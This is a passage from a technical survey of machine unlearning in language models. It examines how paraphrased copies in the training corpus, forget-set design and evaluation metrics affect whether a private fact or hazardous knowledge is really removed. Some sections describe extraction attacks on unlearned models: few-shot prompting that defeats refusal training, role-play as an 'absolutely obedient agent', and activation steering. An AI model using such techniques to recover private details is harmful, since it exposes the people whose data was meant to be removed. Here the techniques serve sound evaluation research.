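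### Private facts and hazardous knowledge

For private facts, the evidence is strongest for restatement and for access through the prompt or a search tool. A single sentence can reveal a diagnosis, and a model with access to a newspaper article can repeat what it says. Deduction is a realistic danger when it requires only two or three plain statements, as in the clinic and minutes examples, although small models often failed at such problems in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Inference from scattered hints is the least certain, since no experiment described here shows a model identifying a private fact from three weak hints in a pretraining corpus.

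Restatement is also the best-supported route for hazardous knowledge, since textbooks repeat much of the research literature. Deduction matters more here than it does for Feld, because so much ordinary science has to stay in the corpus. Deduction also depends on how well the model reasons. A stronger model trained on the same filtered corpus may reach conclusions that the old one couldn't, so a test of the old model would no longer be good evidence.

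There are many more scattered hints about a scientific subject than about one person's medical history, but the model also has to infer something more complex. The mechanism that Wang and colleagues found could link Feld's name to multiple sclerosis because a large model has already learned what the illness is. It is much less clear that the same mechanism could produce a long technical procedure that the model has never learned.

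## What paraphrases left in the corpus do to unlearning

Suppose the developer gives an unlearning method only Dr Amsel's letter, although the model also learned from the four restatements. The method then has to use the wording of one document to undo what the model learned from five.

### Why an update can miss other wordings

Whether gradient ascent on the letter also raises the loss on the biography depends on how much the gradients of the two texts overlap. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, give an approximation for a single step on a forget set F:

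change in the loss on D ≈ η⟨g_F, g_D⟩.

Here η is the step size, g_F and g_D are the gradients of the loss on F and on some other text D, and the angle brackets stand for the dot product. If the product is positive, the step makes D less likely too, but if it is near zero, D is barely affected.

Many methods also train on a retain set R, which adds a second term with its own weight w:

change in the loss on D ≈ η(⟨g_F, g_D⟩ − w⟨g_R, g_D⟩).

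In a toy example, the retain set consists of the four unlisted restatements and four unrelated documents. Every gradient has length 1. The gradients of any two of the five documents that state the diagnosis have a dot product of 0.3, and all other pairs have a dot product of zero. With w = 1, one step raises the loss on the letter by 0.85η and the loss on the biography by only 0.06η. With w = 3, the loss on the letter rises by 0.55η but the loss on the biography falls by 0.41η, so the model becomes more likely to reproduce the biography's line about the illness.

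The effect would usually be weaker in practice, because four restatements are a small fraction of a large retain set. The model also already predicts the restatements well, so training on the retain set would counteract unlearning mainly after those predictions had begun to get worse.

Kim and colleagues measured how far forgetting spreads between different facts about one person. They took a model that had memorised ten facts about each of 20 invented authors and applied gradient ascent to five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer had fallen from almost 1 to 0.31 for those five facts and 0.62 for the other five. It also fell to 0.66 for facts about other authors, so nearly all the loss on the other five was general damage to the model. This result doesn't settle what happens to paraphrases, because two wordings of one fact should have more similar gradients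 than two different facts.

### Planted copies

Xu and colleagues argue that unlearning should also remove the influence of similar samples. They tested this by planting such samples in the training data. For image models, they built three datasets of 500 pictures each from standard collections of digits, clothing and objects. Each dataset included three target pictures and five altered versions of each target, made by blacking out random blocks.

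They then deleted a target, retrained the model from scratch and tried to reconstruct training pictures from its weights. The reconstructions no longer resembled the target unless the dataset contained altered versions of it. In that case they still looked much like the target, and the same happened with a method that takes less compute, fine-tuning the model on changed labels.

This is the basis for their statement that even retraining fails. But the retrained model had never processed the target, only five partly blacked-out copies of it, and a reconstruction of any of these would resemble the target. The experiment shows that the content survives in a reference model trained without the deleted picture, but not that the picture itself still affects the weights.

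Xu and colleagues took 50 pairs of questions and harmful answers from a public safety dataset, had a language model paraphrase each pair 50 times, and added 2,450 other pairs. They fine-tuned several language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on the result. They then applied eight variants of gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and training on random answers, using only the original wording of a target. They did not retrain the models from scratch.

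After unlearning, the models' answers to the paraphrased questions still overlapped more with the training answers than they had before fine-tuning, except with one method that damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer properly. Unlearning the target itself also worked less well in nearly all cases when the training data had included the paraphrases. These models had been trained on the same content 51 times instead of once, so they may have learned it more firmly. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of leaving the paraphrases out of the forget set.

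In a third test, Xu and colleagues trained models without any paraphrases of the targets, unlearned the targets, and then asked the paraphrased questions. The models could still partly answer them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to similar samples left in the training data, but this training data had none. It is more likely that unlearning changed the response to one wording more than the underlying knowledge.

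Their mutual-information argument assumes that the information shared by similar samples is positive, but this quantity can be negative, so the argument covers less than they suggest. Let x and y be independent coin flips, and let M record only whether they match. Neither flip alone reveals anything about M, but together they determine it, so the shared term is −1 bit. The hospital's page and the council minutes work in much the same way. The argument gives a reason to remove restatements, but it doesn't extend to documents that jointly imply the fact.

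### Two sets of questions about one claim

The SciUnlearn benchmark tests the same problem on knowledge that models learned in pretraining. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, collected 438 claims from 245 papers, some in computer science, some in medicine and some that journals later retracted. All the papers are in Dolma, a public corpus used to train the OLMo models. GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, which Paul and colleagues divided into two non-overlapping sets that cover the same claims. If an unlearning method removes a claim, training the model with that method on one set should lower its score on both.

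The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The last column is the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model and claims | Unlearning | Set 1 | Set 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, computer science | None | 94.2 | 89.2 | 58.8 |
| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference on set 1 | 58.2 | 88.2 | 56.4 |
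| OLMo, computer science | Gradient difference on set 2 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 57.5 |
| Llama, computer science | None | 93.7 | 77.6 | 64.7 |
| Llama, computer science | Gradient difference on set 2 | 88.8 | 37.9 | 60.9 |
| Llama, medicine | None | 71.9 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama, medicine | NPO with retain set, on set 1 | 26.7 | 15.4 | 47.3 |
| Llama, retracted | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 64.8 |
| Llama, retracted | NPO with retain set, on set 2 | 44.4 | 1.8 | 56.4 |

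Gradient difference on set 1 lowered OLMo's score by 36 points on the treated questions and by one point on the others. The breakdown by question type makes the reason fairly clear. After this run, OLMo got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions in set 1 wrong, and none of the 101 in set 2. A model that had never encountered the claims would get about half of each set wrong by guessing. Unlearning had made the correct answer less likely, whether it was "true" or "false", so the model often gave the opposite answer, which it could do consistently only if it recognised the question.

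The third row doesn't fit this pattern, because the untreated set fell much more than the treated one. But the errors that Paul and colleagues list by question type for this run imply scores of about 91.6 and 80.6, which would fit. One of the two sets of figures is probably wrong.

In the Llama runs with NPO, scores on both sets fell sharply, but this is poor evidence that the model had forgotten whole claims, because it had also become worse at answering questions. MMLU fell by 8 to 18 points, and a score of 1.8% is far below chance on questions with only a few possible answers each. In the medical run, scores on the retain set rose while MMLU fell, so a developer who checked only the retain set would have missed the damage.

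SciUnlearn doesn't include a model trained without the papers, so it can't show how many correct answers depend on training on them. For example, one claim is that fine-tuning a multilingual model on English job titles improves its results in English and worsens them in other languages, which a model could infer from general knowledge. Paul and colleagues show that OLMo assigns much higher probability to the benchmark answers than to answers drawn from papers published in 2025. But they had used OLMo's answers to select valid questions, and that selection alone would produce some of the difference.

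They also looked at why unlearning spread to the second set for some papers and not for others. Papers with errors in both sets tended to have fewer citations than papers with errors only in the treated set. This pattern held in nine of the twelve comparisons they plotted, some of which also counted the citations of the citing papers. They attribute it to much-cited papers having many summaries and discussions in the corpus, which makes the model's knowledge of them harder to remove. This explanation is plausible and matches the clinic case, but the evidence is only a correlation. Citation counts also vary with a paper's age and field. A paper with many questions is more likely to have an error in each set by chance, and the papers with the most errors did have unusually many questions. Counting the restatements in Dolma, which is public, would be a better test.

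### How the model learned the fact

Citation counts give only a rough indication of how often a claim appeared in a model's training data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, controlled this directly by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people, with each fact given in either one wording or three. They then tried to unlearn some of the facts. The forget set used wordings that were not in the training data, and the test used wordings that were in neither.

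They scored each method by how selectively it forgot. A score of 0.5 means that the model lost the targeted facts and the other facts at the same rate, and higher is better. These are the results for gradient ascent with one wording per fact in the forget set:

| Wordings in training | Llama 2 7B, families | Gemma 2 2B, families | Llama 2 7B, authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every fact | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
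| Three for facts to forget, one for the rest | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| One for facts to forget, three for the rest | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Three for every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Facts were harder to unlearn selectively when the model had learned them from more wordings than the facts around them. When every fact had three wordings, unlearning worked slightly better than when every fact had one. Wu and colleagues suggest that paraphrases help a model organise its knowledge, which makes a single fact easier to isolate. But three wordings also meant three times as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of varied wording from the effect of repetition.

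Feld's diagnosis matches the second row if it appears in five documents and most other facts about her appear in only one or two. A developer could in principle move it to the fourth row by paraphrasing the rest of the corpus, but would have to do so before training. The results come entirely from fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

### How the forget set describes it

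Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, found that unlearning tolerates considerable variation in wording. They changed only the forget set, masking 30% of the tokens in one version and having a language model rewrite each text in another. In other versions, the rewriting also added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies text as machine-written.

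The experiment used RMU on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with biology texts from WMDP, a benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The model answered 63.9% of the test questions correctly before unlearning and 32.3% after unlearning on the original texts. Accuracy was 33.8% after unlearning on masked texts, 31.4% on rewritten texts, and 31.3% and 32.2% on texts with the two kinds of watermark. The resulting models got mostly the same questions wrong, with more than 93% overlap. Results worsened when more than about 30% of the tokens were missing or when a strong watermark garbled the text.

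Wang and colleagues attribute this to key terms. The rewritten texts kept 94.5% of the words that a language model had marked as most relevant to biosecurity, and unlearning on those words alone worked about as well as unlearning on the full text. In the paper's examples, the unlearned models continued passages about vaccine research with strings of punctuation. RMU seems to disrupt the model's activations whenever the field's vocabulary appears, which would explain why the surrounding sentences made so little difference.

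The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Wu and colleagues varied how many wordings of the fact the model had learned from, while Wang and colleagues varied how the forget set described it. Wu and colleagues used only unfamiliar wordings in their forget sets, and gradient ascent still made the model forget the target facts more readily than other facts in most conditions. So a forget set doesn't have to repeat the training text word for word, but a fact with many sources in the corpus is still harder to remove.

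SciUnlearn is harder to reconcile with the tolerance that Wang and colleagues found, because changing the question was enough to restore OLMo's answers. The size of the target may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues removed a whole field and, in a second experiment, the Harry Potter books, so a method could succeed by disrupting everything that used the target's vocabulary. SciUnlearn's retain sets include other facts from the same papers, which share that vocabulary, so a method has to make a narrower change, and the easiest way is to tie it to the exact question. Feld's request is closer to SciUnlearn, since she wants the model to lose one fact but keep its knowledge of her council work. An experiment to test this explanation would have to vary the size of the target, the number of training wordings and the wording of the forget set.

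### Enlarging the forget set

The simplest remedy is to remove known restatements from the retain set, so that the unlearning method stops preserving them. The developer can then add them to the forget set. Xu and colleagues tried something equivalent with images, deleting the pictures most similar to a target before retraining. Once they had deleted five along with the target, the reconstructions no longer resembled it, and accuracy on the clothing dataset fell by only 0.5%. However, they knew there were five altered versions to find, and no developer knows how many restatements of a letter exist.

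If a search has missed some restatements, the developer can write new ones and unlearn those. Xu and colleagues generated paraphrases of each target and added random noise to a language model's activations while unlearning them. The models then answered other paraphrased questions only about as well as they had before fine-tuning, and they lost little general ability. Noise alone left much more of the knowledge in place, so most of the effect probably came from the paraphrases.

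The gains in the more controlled experiment were smaller. For facts that a model had learned in three wordings, Wu and colleagues compared forget sets with one new wording to forget sets with three. The extra wordings raised the selectivity score on the invented families by 0.02 for gradient ascent and by 0.04 to 0.05 for task vectors, but made no difference on the invented authors.

*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the "ideal" forget set as the listed training texts plus all semantically equivalent variants, including paraphrases and logical entailments. To approximate this set for a single statement, its program, BiForget, has the target model rephrase the statement in rounds until new versions add little variety. One round is usually enough.

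As written, the formula combines variants absent from the corpus with exact matches present in it, so it omits paraphrases already in the corpus, such as the blog post about Feld. This is surely a slip, but the treatment of entailment is a deeper problem. The letter entails that Feld has a neurological disease, and adding that statement would widen the forget set. The hospital's page and the minutes are evidence that entails the diagnosis, rather than statements that follow from it, so rephrasing the letter would never produce them.

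Kim and colleagues avoid the corpus altogether and build the forget set from what the model reveals. Their method, CONFS, works in five steps:

1. Ask the model what it knows about a person, giving only the name.
2. Break its answers into single facts, each with a subject, a relation and a value.
3. Ask follow-up questions about those facts, such as when a book that the model mentioned came out.
4. Turn every fact into a question and answer.
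5. Ask each question several times and discard the facts that the model contradicts too often.

This has a clear advantage for Feld, because the diagnosis would appear in the model's answers whether it came from the letter or the blog post. It would also appear if the model had deduced it, provided the answers were consistent. Kim and colleagues accept that the method can't show which document a fact came from, and they keep stable errors in the forget set because users would receive those too.

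CONFS was compared with a forget set made from the original training questions, using TOFU's invented authors. With gradient ascent, the average probability of the answers to be forgotten fell from 0.99 to 0.37 with CONFS and to 0.30 with the original questions. The probability of the retained answers fell to 0.62 with CONFS and to 0.33 with the original questions. Keeping much more of the retained answers is worth the slightly weaker forgetting, although at 0.37 the answers are still far from forgotten.

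CONFS can only remove information that the model reveals in response to the method's questions. A model that reveals nothing about a councillor's health when prompted with her name might still do so when asked a more specific question about the Thursday clinic. The method is also imprecise, since 54% of the facts in the TOFU forget sets CONFS produced had never been taught to the model, compared with 68% and 91% for the alternatives.

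Those extra facts can do harm. In their experiment with 20 authors, Kim and colleagues tried to make a model forget five facts about each author, and added five more per author that it had never learned. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answer about other authors was 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the additions, and the probability of the facts chosen for forgetting was hardly any lower. The gradient for an unknown fact has no specific memory to act on, so it mostly disturbs what the model uses for everything else. A developer who pads Feld's forget set with every illness she might have could therefore damage the model without hiding the diagnosis any better.

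### Knowledge that legitimate documents share

Adding more text also raises the opposite worry, that unlearning will remove knowledge the forget set shares with legitimate documents. This worry motivates two unlearning benchmarks, DUSK and BLUR, in which the forget and retain sets overlap. By this standard, a method that removes everything resembling the forget set fails, however well it scores on forgetting.

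The concern is strongest for published knowledge. Retraction notices and papers reporting failed replications usually repeat the claim they withdraw or dispute. If a developer adds both to the forget set as restatements, the model can no longer warn a user that the claim was retracted. The developer would want the model to stop asserting the claim but still report its history, and can't specify that with a forget set of paraphrases.

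In the clinic case, the concern is a clear reason to protect the hospital's page, but a much weaker reason to protect the newspaper article and the blog post, which got the diagnosis from the leak. The degree of overlap can't determine whether such texts count as legitimate, because that depends on the definition of unlearning, which is disputed. Someone has to decide which facts should survive before choosing the texts.

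Even after that decision, current methods work poorly when one document contains both kinds of fact. Wu and colleagues trained models on paragraphs that each described several facts about a person, then tried to unlearn single facts. With gradient ascent, the selectivity score on the invented families was 0.50 for Llama 2 and 0.47 for Gemma 2, so the models lost the neighbouring facts about as fast as the targets. The scores rose to 0.61 and 0.57 when the training paragraphs gave each fact its own sentence. Feld's biography is therefore a difficult case if it mentions her illness in the same sentence as her election to the council.

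## Testing a model by its answers and its internal activations

The simplest way to check whether an unlearning method worked is to ask the model about Feld's health and read the answer. This requires no access to the corpus or the weights. Researchers have automated this check in several ways, which differ mainly in what they compare the answer with.

### Comparing answers

ROUGE scores measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer. A common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occur in both texts in the same order. If the reference is "Nora Feld has multiple sclerosis", the answer "Nora Feld has chronic migraine" shares three of its five words and scores 0.6, although the diagnosis is wrong. The answer "She suffers from MS" reveals the diagnosis but scores zero.

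In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in TOFU, whose reference answers are full sentences with only a few sensitive words each. They instead used an entailment score, for which a second model judges whether someone reading the answer would infer that the reference answer is true.

TOFU's main metric compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It uses the truth ratio, which Yoon and colleagues describe as the probability a model gives to the correct answer relative to wrong alternatives. The benchmark collects these ratios for every question from both models and applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions.

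A truth ratio can reveal information that a model retains but refuses to give. Suppose the original model gives "multiple sclerosis" a probability of 0.6 and a typical wrong illness 0.01, a ratio of 60. If refusal training divides the probability of every illness by 100, the ratio is still 60. A model that had no information about Feld would have a ratio near 1.

A pass on a small forget set may only mean that there were too few questions to detect a difference. TOFU has 20 questions per author, so a forget set of two authors has 40. With 40 ratios from each model, the gap has to reach about 0.30 before the test rejects at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.10 for 400 ratios. Yoon and colleagues also complain that several later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count a missing answer as success.

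### MUSE's six criteria

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on six criteria. The first three cover what matters to the person asking for removal, and the other three cover what matters to the developer.

| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| No verbatim memorisation | Overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the real one |
| No knowledge memorisation | Overlap between the model's answers to questions about the text and the correct answers |
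| No privacy leakage | Membership inference, compared with a retrained model |
| Utility | Answers to questions about the retain set |
| Scalability | Change in the results as the forget set grows |
| Sustainability | Change in the results over successive requests |

"MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models" tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion parameters, removing either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Most methods reduced both verbatim and knowledge memorisation, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO and task vectors were especially good at removing memorised content, but they also caused the most obvious harm, sharply reducing the models' utility.

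The Harry Potter test includes derivative texts by design. The forget set is the novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki, so a model retrained on the retain set should still be able to answer questions about the main characters and spells. One of the benchmark's questions is what Aunt Petunia tells her son. The answer is a remark about a frying pan, which a wiki would probably leave out. A question about a famous plot twist would be much less useful, because the retrained model could answer it from the wiki. As Yoon and colleagues point out, MUSE nevertheless treats lower overlap as better, regardless of how much overlap the retrained model has.

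### Membership inference when near-copies remain

For privacy leakage, MUSE uses a membership inference method called Min-K% Prob. It takes the least probable few per cent of the tokens in a passage and averages their log-probabilities. If the model was trained on the passage, even the most unusual words should be fairly likely. The result is an AUC, the probability that the method ranks a forget-set passage above a similar passage that was never in the training data. MUSE then calculates

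privacy leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A value far from zero in either direction means unlearning has failed. Either the model still responds to the forget set as it does to training text, or unlearning has made the forget set less familiar than text the model was not trained on.

Near-copies blur this test because they make a deleted text look familiar. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, ten near-copies exposed a passage almost as clearly as ten identical ones. Suppose a forget set consists of many leaked letters, each quoted at length in a newspaper article that stays in the corpus. With invented but plausible AUCs, the scores would be:

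| Model | AUC | Leakage relative to document-removed reference | Leakage relative to content-removed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Document-removed reference | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Content-removed reference | 0.50 | −0.44 | 0 |

If the document-removed reference is the standard, a developer who did nothing would nearly pass, and one who removed every trace of the letters would fail badly. Paraphrases have less effect because the method measures the probability of exact tokens. The blog post about Feld states her diagnosis but would hardly make the letter look familiar.

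*The Erasure Illusion* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and fan fiction based on them, then used NPO to unlearn one novel. When they applied Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test, to the novel's fan fiction, sentences less similar to the novel tended to look less thoroughly unlearned. They consider this a fault in the metric, because the fan fiction builds on the novel. But the fan fiction was in the training data and not in the forget set, so it was correct to classify it as still a member. The experiment shows that membership inference does not measure whether the novel's content is gone.

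A membership test must also work on the original model before a pass can count as evidence of removal. In Chen, Wang and colleagues' *PrivUn* (2026), a study of private details in emails, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.436 before unlearning and 0.424 afterwards. It couldn't detect the emails even in a model trained on them, so its result after unlearning doesn't show whether they were removed.

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2025) reports that a stricter audit could still detect unlearned texts with very high confidence, and describes attacks that compare the model before and after unlearning to find what was removed. Exact unlearning doesn't prevent such attacks. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) used exact unlearning to delete single records from small image classifiers. An attacker with both versions of a classifier could pick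 out the deleted record with an AUC of 0.9998. Anyone who had kept the old model might therefore be able to compare it with the new one and learn that Feld's letter had been in the corpus.

### Opposite errors on the same question

Derivative texts cause output tests to give wrong results in two ways. A model that still encodes the diagnosis can pass because it no longer outputs it, and a correctly retrained model can fail because it learned the diagnosis from the biography. The table shows the likely results for a model trained to refuse questions about Feld's health and for the document-removed reference.

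| Test | Model trained to refuse | Document-removed reference |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the correct answer | Pass | Fail |
| Truth ratio, compared with the document-removed reference | Probably pass | Pass |
| Truth ratio, compared with the content-removed reference | Fail | Fail |
| Membership inference on the letter | Fail | May fail because of the quotation |

Word overlap gives the wrong result for both models if the developer is making the influence claim. For the output claim, it gives the right result for the document-removed reference, but its result for the refusing model is right only while that model keeps refusing.

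Chen and colleagues show how easily a change of prompt can overcome a model's refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on BBC news and on emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and tried 19 variants of unlearning. They asked for each person's details with a standard question, then asked again with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of details recovered when the forget set was 20% of the private data. In the last column, a higher score means better answers about the news articles.

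| Model | Direct question | With examples | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 29.9 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the emails | 0.02 | 5.0 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 0.2 | 23.8 |
| DPO | 0 | 30.6 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |
| Shuffled answers, with retain set | 40.7 | 36.1 | 32.3 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer a substitute response, such as an apology for not knowing. It looked perfect on direct questions, but a few examples drew out as many details as they did from the original model. Training on shuffled answers nearly tripled the leakage, perhaps because the model practised answering that kind of question with private details. NPO looks excellent here, though further training recovered most of the details it had hidden.

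The retrained model in this study is a public Llama model fine-tuned only on the news articles, but Llama's pretraining data may well have included the Enron emails, which have been on the web for two decades. That could explain the 5.0%. Guessing could also explain it, since many work email addresses are based on a person's name.

Gradient ascent reduced leakage to 0.49% for details in the forget set and to 0.43% for details not listed there. Chen and colleagues found that it suppressed unlisted details more when their gradients resembled the forget set's (a correlation of 0.73), while links between people in the email network did not predict suppression. But all the questions used the same template, so the model may have stopped answering questions of that form. It would therefore be risky to conclude that unlearning Feld's letter also removes what the model learned from the biography.

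### Asking the same question many times

Many tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Chatbots usually sample instead, so less probable answers sometimes appear. Raising the temperature makes these answers more common by evening out the probabilities. Lowering top-p makes them rarer, because it restricts the choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

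Reisizadeh and colleagues measure the worst of k sampled answers. If S₁ to Sₖ are the scores of the answers, with 1 for a leak and 0 for no leak, then

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

which is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks. They sampled n = 200 answers per question. If c of these leak, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. With two leaks among 200 answers, for example, leak@10 is 9.8%. Using all 200 answers makes the estimate steadier than drawing just ten.

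The table shows their results on TOFU, averaged over the questions, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and both settings at 1. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds any leaking answers to the forget set.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
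| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient difference | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting is too strong, because even the retrained model produced a correct answer for 62% of the questions within 128 attempts. That model had never been trained on the answers, which are about invented people, so guessing must account for most of this. NPO's leakage is therefore better measured by how far it exceeds the retrained model's, a gap that grows from 0.037 with one answer to 0.123 with 128. BLUR-NPO leaked less than the retrained model throughout. RULE leaked far less, which supports the claim about outputs but also means that the resulting model behaves very differently from a retrained one.

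An example from the MUSE news articles shows why a single correct answer is hard to interpret. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. One of 64 samples from the retrained model gave 669. The sampled text alone doesn't show whether the model guessed a number close to 666 or learned the answer from another article in the retain set.

Leaks are also concentrated in certain questions. If every answer under NPO had the same 20.6% chance of leaking, eight answers per question would expose 84% of the questions. The actual figure is 48%, so some questions must leak often and others rarely or never. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore learns more by asking many different questions than by repeating a few.

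### What a clean result can show

Suppose an auditor asks 300 independent questions about Feld and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. When no leaks are found, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

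A leak rate below 1% can still matter. A model that leaks in 0.5% of its answers has a 22% chance of passing the 300-question test. A journalist with a short script could then sample 200 answers in minutes and would have a 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

Independent observations are also difficult to get. If the auditor writes 30 questions and samples ten answers to each, and each question leaks either every time or never, the 300 answers provide only 30 independent observations. The upper bound is then 9.5%.

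The more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled. Testing three hundred versions of "What illness does Nora Feld have?" doesn't show how the model will respond to "Which councillor goes to the Thursday clinic?", to questions in Polish, or to a prompt optimised to extract the answer. An auditor can't test every prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Nobody knows how to sample these in proportion to what future users and attackers will type.

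Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, compared several ways of questioning the same unlearned models. They trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about 30 famous people. The overlap between its answers and the correct ones was 0.456 for ordinary questions and 0.805 when the prompt told it to play an absolutely obedient agent. When they instead used gradient ascent on the same people, the ordinary score was 0.274 and the role-play lowered it to 0.157. They raised the score to 0.538 by changing the model's activations. To do this, they added noise to the person's name in the prompt, measured how the activations changed, and fed that difference back in while the model answered. On much of TOFU, none of the techniques made much difference.

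The most revealing technique therefore depended on the unlearning method, as did the most revealing kind of question in Qian and colleagues' tests. As in *GONE*, some scores rose after unlearning, probably because of phrasing. Llama 3's score, for example, went from 0.794 to 0.869 after NPO.

Jia and colleagues built test sentences to show what a metric misses. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the forget set and had it write new sentences, favouring words that this training had made more likely. They then rephrased the sentences to move their embeddings away from the forget set, and kept only fluent ones that were far from it and had clearly become more probable after the fine-tuning. They reasoned that a model learns such sentences partly from the forget set, so a good metric should give the sentences and the forget set about the same score.

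The experiments covered three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods, and each of the 18 results was scored with seven metrics. In 61.1% of the 126 comparisons, the average scores for the new sentences and the forget set differed by more than half a standard deviation, and the new sentences usually seemed less thoroughly forgotten. Differences this large were most common for a novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by biology texts related to weapons (22 of 42) and toxic comments (17 of 42).

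The procedure selects difficult cases, so these percentages are not failure rates for ordinary paraphrases. When Jia and colleagues relaxed the distance requirement, the differences shrank, in some cases almost to zero. They also had no retrained model for comparison. Fine-tuning on a fantasy novel makes other fantasy prose more likely too, and a model retrained without the novel might assign many of these sentences an equally high probability. The study gives good reason to test on text outside the forget set, but it doesn't show how much of the remaining knowledge came from the forget set.

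### Why outputs cannot show that data are gone

More questions and better scores would reduce these problems, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that they can't eliminate them. Let f be the original model and g any model with acceptable outputs, such as the content-removed reference. From an input x, each model computes a set of internal features, h_f(x) or h_g(x). The last step of g turns its features into the outputs V·h_g(x) + b, where V is a table of weights and b is a list of constants.

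Now build a wider model that computes both sets of features side by side and gives those from f a weight of zero:

output = V·h_g(x) + 0·h_f(x) + b.

This wider model gives the same output as g for every input, so the two models get the same score on any measure that depends only on outputs, including accuracy, membership inference through queries, and distance from a retrained model's outputs. But it still contains all of f's final features, and anyone who can inspect it can read from them whatever they could have read from the original.

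The proof assumes that the test uses only outputs and that the kind of model under test has room for the extra features. Without that room, outputs can sometimes be enough. For example, if an auditor knows the features and only the final weights are in doubt, the outputs for enough different inputs determine those weights completely.

Despite this result, an output test can still prove that knowledge is present, since one specific and unguessable answer is enough. The proof also doesn't show that NPO or RMU produces anything like the wider model. If Feld cares only about people who use the model through a chat window, the wider model is harmless, because no prompt could extract her diagnosis from it. The proof matters for the availability claim only when someone else can get the weights, but it always matters for the influence claim.

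Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and deleted the output for the digit 3. Its accuracy on threes fell to zero, but its hidden layers were unchanged. They also compared 14 ways of making a network forget the digit. Almost all of them reduced accuracy on threes to 0.6% or less, so one could hardly tell good methods from bad ones by their outputs. They didn't test language models, but their argument doesn't depend on images.

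### Looking inside the model

Internal tests usually rely on a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict something from a model's activations. An auditor looking for Feld's diagnosis could fit a probe on the activations for the names of many people whose illnesses the model is known to have learned, then apply it to the activations for her name.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that probes could still recover information about forgotten data from language models that appeared to have unlearned it. They also compared activations from before and after unlearning. If Y is the forgotten data, B the activations before and A those after, then the information that B and A together hold about Y splits into four parts:

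I(Y; B, A) = shared + only in B + only in A + only in the combination.

They count the shared part as residual knowledge. Models with more of it tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks that reconstruct the data, so it seems to measure something that matters in practice.

For Feld's letter, though, the shared part would be large even with perfect unlearning. The original model and the document-removed reference both contain her diagnosis because both were trained on the biography. An audit that compares only the models before and after unlearning would count this shared information as residue of the letter.

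Chen and colleagues compared the layers of their email models in a similar way. After NPO, activations stayed at least 98% similar to the original model's until layer 24 of 28, whereas after RMU, similarity had fallen to 83% by layer 20. They conclude that NPO's forgetting is shallow. Their results from further training support this conclusion, but the similarity figures alone don't, because a retrained model might also be 98% similar to the original in most layers.

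### Comparing layers with retrained models

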